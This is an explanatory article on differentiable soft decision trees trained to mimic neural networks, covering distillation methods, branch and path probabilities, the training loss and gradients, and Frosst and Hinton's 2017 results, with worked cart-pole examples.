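# Differentiable Decision Trees as Interpretable Mimics of Neural Networks

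## Why copy a neural network into a decision tree

A differentiable decision tree is a decision tree whose tests give graded answers instead of yes or no. This makes it possible to train the whole tree by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the error. Researchers often use these trees to mimic neural networks. They record a working network's outputs on many inputs, then train a tree to produce the same outputs. A person can follow a small tree from top to bottom, which almost nobody can do with a network, so people can use the copy to explain what the network does or to replace it.

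### Networks, policies and trees

Most networks that people copy this way are classifiers or policies. A classifier takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit or a loan applicant's record, and outputs a class, usually by computing a probability for each class. A policy takes the state of an environment and outputs an action or a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its return, which is the total reward it collects over an episode.

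Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, use "black-box access" to mean being able to query a model without seeing inside it. A neural network can be a black box even to someone who has all its weights. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, explained that the effect of any one unit in a middle layer depends on what all the other units in that layer are doing, so its role makes little sense in isolation. They added that a network can base reliable outputs on a very large number of weak statistical regularities, and nothing inside it separates the real ones from accidents of the training sample. They advised giving up on explanations built from individual hidden units. Many interpretability researchers have kept trying to build them, but the advice explains why Frosst and Hinton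 copied the network into a tree instead.

An ordinary decision tree is a kind of flow chart. Each inner node tests one feature of the input against a threshold, the answer determines the branch, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the output. Take the cart-pole task, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A cart on a track balances an upright pole. The controller receives four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and its speed of rotation) and at each moment pushes the cart left or right. A controller with three inner nodes might look like this, with thresholds made up for the example:

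- Node 1: does the pole lean to the right? If yes, go to node 2; if no, go to node 3.
- Node 2: is the pole swinging back to the left faster than 0.5 radians per second? If yes, push left; if no, push right.
- Node 3: is the pole swinging back to the right faster than 0.5 radians per second? If yes, push right; if no, push left.

Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and swings left at 0.8 radians per second. Node 1 leads to node 2, which leads to a push to the left, and this slows the swing before the pole can fall to the left. Anyone can check this reasoning and see that none of the tests use the cart's position, so this controller might keep the pole up while the cart drifts off the end of the track.

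### Training one model on another's outputs

Distillation means training a second model on the outputs of a first, called the teacher. When the second model is a tree, it is called a mimic tree, surrogate or student. To copy a classifier, researchers run the teacher on a collection of inputs and fit the tree to its answers. To copy a policy, they let the teacher act in its environment and record which action it takes in each state. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) used a neural policy from *Stable-baselines3*, a widely used software library, to generate a large set of state-action pairs, fitted a tree to them and then cut the tree back to a readable size.

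When a decision tree is trained on the original data alone, every split divides the data, so the nodes near the bottom depend on a handful of examples and tend to overfit them. Training the tree to copy a neural network provides more examples, because the network can label any number of newly generated inputs.

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented an early test of the idea, an algorithm named TREPAN. It grows a tree one node at a time. Before choosing each node's test, it queries the network on artificial inputs that would reach that node, so that each choice is based on at least 1,000 cases. On a heart-disease data set of only 303 patients, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, the TREPAN tree 81.8%, and C4.5, a standard tree algorithm working from the data alone, 71.0%. On the other three tasks,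 the TREPAN tree's lead over C4.5 was only one to about three points, and on one of them it was not statistically significant. The TREPAN trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They were also compact. For recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 inner nodes and the C4.5 tree had 155, although each TREPAN node could combine several conditions and so took longer to read.

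### Explaining, replacing, compressing

People copy networks into trees for different purposes, and the literature often runs these together.

When the goal is to explain the teacher, the teacher stays in use and the tree serves as a description of it. The tree is then judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely it agrees with the teacher, including on the teacher's mistakes. If a network wrongly refuses loans to some group of applicants, a good explanatory tree refuses them too. Vidal and Ferry cite computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error. The reader has to consider problems in both models as well as the differences between them.

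Frosst and Hinton used the network to help train a tree that would replace it at test time. An explanation of any output is then exact, because it comes from the model that produced the output. The tree loses some accuracy compared with the network, and its fidelity to the network matters only so far as it improves results on the true labels or, for a policy, the return. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* measures performance after each cut, so that a user can see how much each simplification reduces the reward.

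The goal of compression is a smaller or faster model, whether or not people can read it. Trees sometimes achieve this. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 2022 tree by Dai and colleagues that needed 1.1% as many parameters as the network it copied. But soft trees aren't always much smaller than networks. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) includes a soft tree with 63 inner nodes and 64 leaves. It had 445 parameters, only slightly fewer than the neural network it was compared with, and scored about 90% while the network scored about 98%. It clearly beat the ordinary trees, but the researchers said it offered little or no interpretability, and a mimic tree of that size would explain very little even if its fidelity were high.

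The aims of replacing a network and explaining it can also conflict. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), the task was to distinguish polynomials with real roots from those with complex roots. For quadratics, a neural network working from the raw coefficients reached 99.3% accuracy. Decision trees given only the ratio *b*²/*ac* reached 100%, with a threshold near 4.0, the value that theory predicts. Such a tree is an ideal replacement for the network, but it can't fully explain the network's behavior because it gives the right answer where the network makes mistakes. When the researchers distilled networks into trees, they measured agreement with the network and accuracy on the truth separately. Readers need to know which of the two a study reports to interpret its results.

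### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is a single model that mimics the teacher across its whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate mimics it only near one input. The best-known local method, LIME (2016), samples inputs around that one, runs the teacher on them, and fits a simple model, such as a short weighted sum, to the outputs. This can show a loan applicant which features counted in her case, but Frosst and Hinton objected that LIME needs a new surrogate for each input.

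A mimic tree is normally a global surrogate, but it also provides local explanations, because each input follows a path from the root to a leaf. Saulières therefore classes tree surrogates as explanations of the policy and treats explanations of single actions as derived from them.

The word "global" needs some caution. Vidal and Ferry note that the most common surrogates have to agree with the teacher only on a finite set of inputs. A competent cart-pole policy keeps the pole close to upright, so records of its behaviour contain hardly any steep angles. The mimic tree will still return an action for a steep angle, but there is no reason to think the teacher would return the same one.

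### Why the tests have to be smooth

TREPAN copied networks without gradients, and greedy methods like it are still the usual way to build a tree. A greedy algorithm finds the test that best separates the outputs at the root, fixes it, and repeats the search on each branch. But the best single test can be a poor start for the whole tree. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) shows this on data about survival after a heart attack. CART, another standard greedy algorithm, splits first on a score for heart wall motion because that is the best single split. A more accurate tree applies different thresholds to the score depending on whether the patient has fluid around the heart.

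Gradient descent would adjust all the tests together, but the gradient for a yes-or-no test's threshold is always either zero or undefined. Suppose the recorded cart-pole states that reach node 2 include leftward swings of 0.42 and 0.61 radians per second and nothing in between. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes no output, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. At 0.61, one output flips abruptly and the gradient is undefined. The choice of feature raises a similar problem, because there is no small step from testing the angle to testing the speed.

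In a soft decision tree, a node sends each input down both branches, in proportions that depend smoothly on how far the input lies from the threshold. A swing of 0.61 might go 60% one way and 40% the other. A small shift in the threshold slightly changes the proportions and therefore the tree's output, so training can follow the slope of the error. Most soft trees also test a weighted sum of all the features, so training can move weight gradually from one feature to another. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001) argued for smooth splits on these grounds in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*. They acknowledged that smooth splits make the tree somewhat less interpretable, because every input reaches every leaf to some degree and no single leaf accounts for the prediction.

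That trade is no longer necessary, because Marton and colleagues trained trees with hard, one-feature tests by gradient descent. They used the hard test to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, extends the method to reinforcement learning but acknowledges that greedy methods such as CART are still the most widely used.

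### Where the method comes from

The differentiable mimic tree combines two older ideas, copying a network into a tree and softening the tree's splits. TREPAN copied networks into trees with hard splits, and soft splits came from separate work that didn't involve a teacher network. Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, a memo published the next year in *Neural Computation*, described a tree with a small gating network at each inner node and a simple linear model, the "expert", at each leaf. The gates blend the experts' outputs, and gradient descent can train the whole tree together. Suárez and Lutsko (1999), in *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, started from a finished CART tree, made its splits fuzzy, and tuned them jointly with a rule similar to backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in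 neural networks. In 2017 Frosst and Hinton combined the two ideas. They took Jordan and Jacobs's tree, replaced each expert with a fixed distribution over the classes, and trained the result with the help of a neural network's predictions. Their design is still in use, and Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, reimplemented it for PyTorch, a current machine-learning library.

Tree surrogates are now common, at least for policies. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, up to 2024, and found 34 that explain a policy through a surrogate model. Seventeen of those use a decision tree, more than any other form, followed by graphs with nine. The count includes both ordinary and differentiable trees, so it doesn't show much about how common differentiable ones are. Ten other works have no teacher and learn the policy or its value estimates directly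 as a tree.

### Same outputs, different workings

Frosst and Hinton wrote that their tree mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". This difference hardly matters when the tree replaces the network, but it is the main difficulty when the tree is used to explain the network. If the three-node controller pushes the same way as a neural policy in every recorded state, a reader knows which push to expect in similar states. But the network may not compare the angle with zero before it takes the swing into account, as the tree does. It may compute a single weighted sum of all four numbers, and a quite different tree might fit the same records just as well.

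The rules a tree can represent also depend on the features its builders supply. The trees for quadratics could represent a textbook rule because the researchers had included the right ratio as a feature. For quintic polynomials, where no such ratio was available, they found no interpretable rules.

A tree's agreement with a network's outputs is therefore evidence about the network, but it is not obvious when that evidence is strong or which of the network's properties it concerns.

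## How a soft decision tree turns an input into a prediction

A soft decision tree of depth *d* has *d* layers of inner nodes above a final layer of 2^d leaves. Frosst and Hinton fixed this shape before training, so training changed only the numbers stored at the nodes and leaves. To process an input, the tree computes a branch probability at every inner node and multiplies these probabilities along each path to determine how much each leaf counts.

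### Scores and branch probabilities

Each inner node stores a filter *w*, which has one weight for each input feature, and a single number *b*, the bias. For an input *x*, the node multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result is the node's score, *w·x + b*. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−z), then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

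p(right) = σ(β(*w·x + b*))

The inverse temperature β controls how sharply the node separates its inputs. With β = 1, a score of 0 gives the right-hand branch a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives it about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives it about 0.12. The left-hand branch gets the remaining probability.

*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) uses the sigmoid for the left branch and subtracts a threshold instead of adding a bias. The two versions can represent the same trees, because reversing the sign of a node's weights and bias swaps its branches. But anyone comparing filters from two papers has to check which branch a positive score makes more likely.

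### Why the splits are oblique

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) contrast the ordinary one-feature test with the soft one, which applies the sigmoid to a weighted sum of all the features. With two features, the inputs with a score of zero form a straight line, which is slanted unless one of the weights is zero. Researchers call a slanted split oblique. A single-feature split is called axis-aligned because its line is parallel to an axis.

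The cart-pole task shows why oblique splits are useful. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a hand-written rule for it: push right if 3 × angle + angular velocity is greater than zero, and otherwise push left. (Positive numbers mean a lean or swing to the right.) The velocity at which the push should change depends on the angle. It is −0.3 radians per second at an angle of 0.1 and −0.6 at an angle of 0.2. A single oblique node can hold this whole rule, but a tree of single-feature tests has to approximate the slanted line with a staircase, and each extra step needs more nodes.

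The disadvantage is that a reader has to make sense of many weights at once. Yang measured this with an "effective number of features". To calculate it, Yang converted a node's absolute weights into shares that add up to 1, squared the shares, and divided 1 by the sum of the squares. Four equal weights give 4, while the weights 3 and 1 in the cart-pole rule give 1.6. When Yang trained soft trees without a penalty on the weights, the average node effectively used 8.9 of the 13 features in a wine data set and 45.3 of the 64 pixels in small images of digits.

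A penalty for spreading the weight widely reduced these averages to 1.5 and 9.1. Accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9% on the wines and rose from 92.3% to 94.6% on the digits. Two standard penalties on the size of the weights raised digit accuracy further while leaving 30 or more effective features, so the improvement probably didn't come from using fewer pixels. Other researchers convert each node into a single-feature test after training.

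Weights are also comparable only if the features are on similar scales. If someone recorded the pole's angle in degrees instead of radians, the same test would need an angle weight about 57 times smaller, and the angle would look unimportant.

### Path probabilities and leaf distributions

A leaf's path probability is the product of the branch probabilities along the path from the root. The two branches at each node split all the probability that reaches it, so the leaves' path probabilities always add up to 1. In deep trees, these products can become very small. *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (Temel, 2026) adds the logarithms of the branch probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which avoids losing numerical precision.

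Each leaf stores one score for each class or action. The softmax function turns these scores into a leaf distribution by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If a leaf's scores are 2.2 for "push right" and 0 for "push left", the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.9 and 0.1.

Frosst and Hinton jokingly called each leaf a "bigot" because, after training, its output is the same for every input. The input affects the prediction only through the path probabilities.

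### A worked example

Consider a tree of depth 2 that receives two of the four cart-pole numbers, the angle and the angular velocity. The pole leans 0.1 radians to the right and is falling further that way at 0.2 radians per second, so *x* = (0.1, 0.2). The root uses the weights from the hand-written rule, and the other values are made up:

- Root: *w* = (3, 1), *b* = 0
- Left child: *w* = (0, 2), *b* = −0.8
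- Right child: *w* = (10, 0), *b* = 0

The root's score is 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5. With β = 1, the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.622 for going right and 0.378 for going left. The left child's score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.401 for going right. The right child's score is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which gives 0.731. Each child happens to test a single feature because its other weight is zero, but the test is still soft.

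| Branches taken | Path probability at β = 1 | Path probability at β = 5 | Leaf's probability of "push right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.378 × 0.599 = 0.226 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| Left, right | 0.378 × 0.401 = 0.152 | 0.009 | 0.6 |
| Right, left | 0.622 × 0.269 = 0.167 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| Right, right | 0.622 × 0.731 = 0.455 | 0.918 | 0.9 |

### Average or most probable leaf

The two main ways to get a prediction from these numbers are to average the leaf distributions, weighted by their path probabilities, or to use only the leaf with the highest path probability. At β = 1, the average is 0.226 × 0.05 + 0.152 × 0.6 + 0.167 × 0.3 + 0.455 × 0.9, or about 0.56 for "push right", while the single leaf gives 0.9.

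Both favour a push to the right here, but they can differ. If the angle and velocity are halved to 0.05 and 0.1, the average falls to 0.49, which slightly favours pushing left. The most probable leaf is still the one on the far right, and it still predicts 0.9, although its path probability is now only 0.35.

Frosst and Hinton found that averaging gave marginally better accuracy on test data, but they chose the most probable leaf because its predictions are easier to explain. The explanation consists of the filters along the path to that leaf and the branch taken at each. An average depends on every filter in the tree, which at depth 8 means 255 filters instead of 8. Each extra level adds one filter to the path but roughly doubles the number in the tree. Ding and colleagues also use the most probable leaf for their tree policies, accepting a possible small loss of accuracy. *SkillTree* (Wen,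 Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the decision path of a robot-control policy in the same way.

*Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (2023) gives a different reason for the choice, which is that it avoids the growing cost of prediction.

An average has to include every leaf, as *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* correctly says, and the number of leaves doubles with each level. Finding the most probable leaf also takes some searching. The method that needs the least computation is to start at the root and always take the likelier branch, but this can miss the most probable leaf. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers for a hierarchy of labels, where the likelier first branch leads to a label with a probability of 0.28 and the other branch leads to one with 0.405.

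In the worked tree, following the more probable branch at each node can also miss the most probable leaf. Suppose the pole leans 0.16 radians to the left and swings to the right at 0.45 radians per second. The root gives the left branch a probability of 0.51, and the left child then slightly favours its right branch. This path ends at a leaf that favours pushing right and has a path probability of 0.27. The most probable leaf is on the other side of the root, with a path probability of 0.41, and favours pushing left.

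The one-path explanation is also incomplete in this example. The path to the most probable leaf takes the root's less likely branch, so the root's filter can't explain why the path goes that way. It goes that way because the probability on the left side is split almost evenly between two leaves, which a reader can see only by looking at nodes off the path. This can't happen when a leaf's path probability is above 0.5, because every branch leading to it must then be the more likely one.

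The most probable leaf can also depend on how the tree divides its leaves. Temel describes deepening a tree by replacing a leaf with a node that sends half of the probability to each of two identical copies. This doesn't change the average over the leaves, but it can change which leaf is most probable. For the input (0.05, 0.1), splitting the far-right leaf this way divides its path probability of 0.35 into two of 0.175, so the far-left leaf, at 0.28, becomes the most probable. The most probable leaf's prediction for "push right" then drops from 0.9 to 0.05.

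### Other ways to combine the leaves

Yang averages the scores stored at the leaves and then applies the softmax. In the worked example, this gives almost the same result as averaging the probabilities at β = 1, but at β = 5 it gives 0.86 for "push right" instead of 0.84. Leaves with extreme scores have more influence under this method, and a leaf's path probability no longer equals its share of the prediction.

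A soft decision tree can also pick one path at random, using the branch probabilities. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) uses sampling to avoid evaluating every leaf. The mean of many samples approaches the ordinary average, but individual samples can give different answers for the same input. As *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* (2023) explains, the ordinary average is a deterministic function of the input, even though researchers describe the branching in terms of probability.

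### What the inverse temperature changes

Raising β from 1 to 5 multiplies the scores in the worked example by five. The root's probability of going right rises from 0.622 to 0.924, and the far-right leaf's path probability from 0.455 to 0.918. The average rises to about 0.84, much closer to the most probable leaf's value of 0.9. As β grows without limit, the sigmoid approaches a yes-or-no step, as *Analyzing Tree Architectures in Ensembles via Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) notes, and the average approaches 0.9. At β = 0, all four leaves count equally and the average is about 0.46 for every input.

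Frosst and Hinton introduced β to avoid very soft decisions. However, multiplying β by five has the same effect as multiplying every weight and bias by five, so training can sharpen a tree without changing β. β alone therefore doesn't determine how sharp a tree's decisions are. In Silva and colleagues' formula, each node has its own steepness, which training adjusts along with the weights.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* tested how the sharpness of branching affects accuracy, using made-up data with two features and four classes. It reports sharpness as a temperature, 1/β. At β = 1, the soft tree classified 90.4% of test cases correctly when it used all its leaves, but only 83.1% when each node sent the input entirely down its likelier branch. Fixing β at 100 narrowed the gap but made training harder, and accuracy fell to 77.6%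 and 76.1%. Raising β gradually from 1 to 100 during training gave the best results, 91.9% and 91.8%, so in this simple test, following a single path barely reduced accuracy once the branching was sharp enough.

### Counting the parameters

Ding and colleagues give a formula for the number of parameters in a soft tree with *R* inputs, *O* outputs and depth *d*:

(R + 1)(2^d − 1) + O · 2^d

The first term covers the 2^d − 1 inner nodes, each with *R* weights and a bias. The second term covers the 2^d leaves, each with *O* scores. The worked tree has two inputs, two outputs and depth 2, so it has 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 17 parameters.

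Papers count depth in different ways. The bridge study says its 445-parameter tree has a depth of seven because it counts the layer of leaves, whereas the formula gives 445 with *d* = 6. An example by Ding and colleagues mistakenly gives 343 parameters for a tree with eight inputs, four outputs and depth 5. The formula gives 407, which matches their table of results.

For images, the filters account for nearly all the parameters. Frosst and Hinton used a tree of depth 8 to classify handwritten digits. With 784 pixels and 10 classes, this tree has 785 × 255 = 200,175 parameters at its inner nodes and 10 × 256 = 2,560 at its leaves, for a total of 202,735. Explaining a prediction by its most probable leaf requires only the eight filters on the path to that leaf and the leaf's distribution, but those still contain 6,290 numbers.

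## Training the tree on a classifier's outputs

Frosst and Hinton trained a tree with 202,735 parameters to classify handwritten digits. They first trained a neural network on labelled images, then combined its predictions with the true labels to make the tree's training targets. They fixed the tree's depth in advance and trained it by mini-batch gradient descent, which updates every filter, bias and leaf together after each small batch of examples.

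### What soft targets add

Soft targets, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each class, contain more information than labels because they also distinguish between the wrong classes. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) give an example with four classes in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*. For a picture of a dog, the label assigns 1 to "dog" and 0 to "cow", "cat" and "car", while the soft targets assign 0.9 to "dog", 0.1 to "cat", one in a million to "cow" and one in a billion to "car". A tree trained only on the label can't learn from this picture that some dogs look like cats.

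The two smallest probabilities have almost no effect on training. Dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature τ before the softmax makes them larger. At τ = 5, the example becomes about 0.58 for "dog", 0.37 for "cat", 0.04 for "cow" and 0.01 for "car". (This temperature softens the targets and has nothing to do with β, which sharpens the tree's branching.)

Frosst and Hinton don't give the proportions in which they mixed labels and predictions. Yoo and Sael (2019), in *EDIT*, averaged the two equally so that the student would learn less from the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 for a picture of a dog, the averaged target is 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog". The true class always gets at least half, so the target never favours a wrong answer, however confident the teacher was. This suits a tree that will replace the teacher, but a tree meant to explain the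 teacher needs to reproduce its mistakes too.

### Adding unlabelled and synthetic inputs

Frosst and Hinton suggested enlarging the training set by having the teacher label either unlabelled data or artificial inputs from a generative model of the real data. These inputs have no true labels, so the teacher's predictions are the only training target.

A tree trained on artificial inputs can also match the network poorly on real data. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight data sets, mostly from banking and medicine. They drew 10,000 random inputs, ran a neural network on them, and trained soft trees on its outputs by Frosst and Hinton's method. On real test data, tree and network agreed on 82.8% of cases on average when the random inputs came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, on 76.1% with a mixture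 of distributions, and on 51.3% with a standard normal distribution. Drawing more random inputs did not improve the agreement.

The normal distribution may have done poorly because many of its values fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that the researchers assumed for features. Only about a third of draws from a standard normal distribution land in that range, and with nine features, fewer than one input in 10,000 would have every feature within it. But the uniform distribution also did badly in some cases. Its trees matched the network on every test case in two of the data sets, but on only 38.8% of cases in one about credit-card defaults.

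For the same credit-card network, Marton and colleagues examined an ordinary tree trained on random inputs. It agreed with the network on 82.7% of those inputs but only 25.3% of the real clients. Its first split was on whether a past payment was above 373,000, which was true of six of the 30,000 clients. Someone with only the random inputs would have seen the 82.7% agreement and had no reason to doubt the tree.

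### The loss

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For each leaf, it takes the cross-entropy between the target and the leaf distribution, which is large when the leaf gives little probability to classes that the target favours. It then weights each leaf's cross-entropy by the path probability and adds up the results:

L(*x*) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(*x*) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk

Here P_ℓ is the path probability of leaf ℓ, T_k is the target probability of class *k*, Q_ℓk is the leaf's probability for that class, and log is the natural logarithm.

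The cart-pole tree from the previous section can serve as an example, with "push right" and "push left" as its two classes. Suppose that β = 1 and the teacher gives "push right" a probability of 0.8 for the same input.

| Leaf | Path probability | Leaf's probability of "push right" | Cross-entropy | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.226 | 0.05 | 2.41 | 0.544 |
| Left, right | 0.152 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.090 |
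| Right, left | 0.167 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.173 |
| Right, right | 0.455 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.248 |

The loss is 1.055, and about half of it comes from the far-left leaf. The loss for this target cannot fall below 0.50, the cross-entropy between the target and a leaf that matches it exactly.

Anyone implementing the method should know that equation 3 in Frosst and Hinton's paper contains a mistake. It places a logarithm around the whole sum:

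−log(Σ_ℓ P_ℓ Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk)

Probabilities are at most 1, so their logarithms are zero or negative. The sum is therefore also zero or negative, which makes the outer logarithm undefined. The sentence that introduces the equation describes the correct loss, a cross-entropy for each leaf weighted by its path probability. Yoo and Sael repeat the mistake in their distillation loss and their algorithm. Their formula for training without a teacher omits the outer logarithm but also the minus sign, so minimising it would make the predictions worse. Negating the sum before taking its logarithm would give a defined but different loss. It would divide each example's gradient by that example's weighted cross-entropy, and so put extra weight on examples the tree already fits well.

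### Why the loss is an upper bound

Another option is to average the leaf distributions first and then compute a single cross-entropy, as Temel does. Jensen's inequality relates the two losses. The function −log is convex, meaning that its value at an average is never greater than the average of its values. For each class *k*, this gives

−log(Σ_ℓ P_ℓ Q_ℓk) ≤ −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ log Q_ℓk

When both sides are multiplied by T_k and summed over the classes, the left side becomes the loss of the averaged prediction and the right side becomes Frosst and Hinton's loss. Reducing their loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. In the example, the averaged prediction for "push right" is 0.56 and the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.63, compared with 1.055 for Frosst and Hinton's loss.

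The gap exists because the leaves' errors can cancel when their predictions are averaged. Suppose the target is 50/50 and an input reaches two leaves with equal probability, one giving "push right" a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Their average matches the target and has a loss of 0.69, but the path-weighted loss is 2.31 because each leaf's prediction is far from the target. Frosst and Hinton's loss thus trains each leaf to predict well on its own, which suits their decision to use only the most probable leaf. That leaf's loss is at most L divided by its path probability.

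### How the gradients reach leaves and nodes

Let φ_k be the score that a leaf stores for class *k*. The derivative of the leaf's cross-entropy with respect to φ_k is Q_k − T_k. Since the loss weights the leaf by its path probability P, the gradient is

P(Q_k − T_k)

The gradient for the "push right" score at the far-right leaf is 0.455 × (0.9 − 0.8), or about 0.05. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the score slightly. At the far-left leaf, the gradient is 0.226 × (0.05 − 0.8), or about −0.17, so the score rises by nearly four times as much. Over the whole training set, the adjustments to a leaf's scores cancel out when its distribution equals the average target, weighted by each input's probability of reaching the leaf.

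For an inner node, let P be the probability of reaching the node and *p* the probability of going right from there. Let C_R and C_L be the costs of the right and left subtrees, meaning the loss the input would have if it started at that child. The node's share of the loss is P(*p*·C_R + (1 − *p*)·C_L), so a small increase in *p* changes the loss at the rate P(C_R − C_L). The sigmoid's slope is β·*p*(1 − *p*). The gradient at the node's score is the product of these:

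β · P · *p*(1 − *p*) · (C_R − C_L)

Multiplying this by a feature's value gives the gradient for that feature's weight. At the root of the example tree, *p* is 0.622, and the loss is 0.68 for the right subtree and 1.68 for the left. The gradient for the root's score is 0.235 × (0.68 − 1.68), or about −0.24, so training raises the score and sends more of this input to the right subtree, which has the lower loss.

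### Why some nodes stop learning

A saturated node sends nearly all of an input's probability down one branch. Its gradient contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but 0.0099 when *p* is 0.99 and about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.9999. The node therefore hardly learns, even if it sends the input down the wrong branch. The leaves on the other branch hardly learn either, because their gradients contain their small path probabilities. Their predictions stay poor, so sending more probability to them would do little to reduce the loss.

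A large β makes saturation more likely. Raising β from 1 to 5 increases β·*p*(1 − *p*) from 0.25 to 1.25 for a score of 0, but reduces it from 0.20 to 0.03 for a score of 1. With a β of 100, only inputs very close to a node's boundary have any real effect on its weights.

Deep nodes learn slowly because of the factor P. For each input, the probabilities of the 128 inner nodes in the last layer of a depth-8 tree sum to 1, so they average 1/128. If everything else were equal, these nodes' gradients would be 128 times smaller than the root's.

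The gradient is also zero when both subtrees have the same loss. Temel found that this makes the deepening method described earlier fail. In that method, a new node splits a leaf's probability evenly between two identical copies of the leaf. The new node gets no gradient and the copies get equal gradients, so the copies stay identical and the extra level never learns. Temel proved this for the loss of the averaged prediction, and the formula above gives the same result for Frosst and Hinton's loss, because identical children have equal losses.

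In Temel's experiments on a data set of small digit images, a tree deepened in this way reached 36.9% accuracy, while a tree of the same depth trained from scratch reached 92.5%. Adding a little random noise to the copies raised the deepened tree's accuracy to 92.1%, and a tenfold change in the amount of noise made almost no difference. Exact copying did not lower accuracy on average over 13 data sets with two classes, since two leaves were usually enough, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 40.2 percentage points over seven data sets with more classes.

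### The balance penalty

Frosst and Hinton saw saturation in practice. Their trees tended to get stuck with one or more nodes sending almost all the probability to the same side. To prevent this, they added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. For each node, they computed the average probability of going right, α, weighting each input by its probability of reaching the node:

α = Σ_x P(*x*) *p*(*x*) / Σ_x P(*x*)

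The node then adds this amount to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

−λ(0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α))

A 50/50 split costs 0.69λ, the minimum. A 90/10 split costs 1.20λ and a 99/1 split costs 2.31λ.

The penalty doesn't discourage sharp decisions, because it depends on the average probability. If a node sends half its inputs right with a probability of 0.99 and the other half with a probability of 0.01, its α is 0.5 and the penalty is at its minimum. The penalty also works where the main loss has almost no gradient. If a node gives every input the same probability of going right, the penalty's gradient for the node's bias is βλ(α − 0.5). When that probability is 0.99, the penalty's gradient is 0.49βλ, while the gradient from the main loss contains the factor 0.0099.

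Using both branches equally is a reasonable aim near the root but often a bad one lower down. Suppose a node just above the leaves receives nine images of a 3 for every image of an 8. The correct split is 90/10, but its penalty is 0.51λ higher than that of a 50/50 split, which would mix up the digits. Frosst and Hinton therefore made the penalty proportional to 2^−d for a node at depth *d*. In the last inner layer of a depth-8 tree, this reduces the difference to 0.004λ. Each layer has twice as many nodes as the one above, so the decay gives every layer the same total weight.

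α is also hard to estimate at deep nodes. With a batch of 64 images, a node at depth 7 receives on average half an image's worth of probability, so α could vary widely from batch to batch. Frosst and Hinton therefore kept a running average over recent batches, with a window that grows exponentially with depth. If the window covers one batch at the root and doubles at each level, a node at depth 7 averages over 128 batches and receives about as much data as the root receives in one. They wrote that the decay and the longer windows together gave much better test accuracy, but they gave no figures for trees without them.

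### What Frosst and Hinton found in 2017

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on three data sets. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. Connect4 contains board positions from the game, and the task is to predict the outcome. Letter contains numerical measurements of printed capital letters. All the tree results use the most probable leaf.

| Data set | Tree depth | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
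|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation raised the tree's accuracy by two to three percentage points each time. This closed about half of the gap to the teacher on MNIST, but only about a sixth on Letter, where the teacher was an ensemble of several networks. The paper gives single figures and doesn't report how much they varied over repeated runs.

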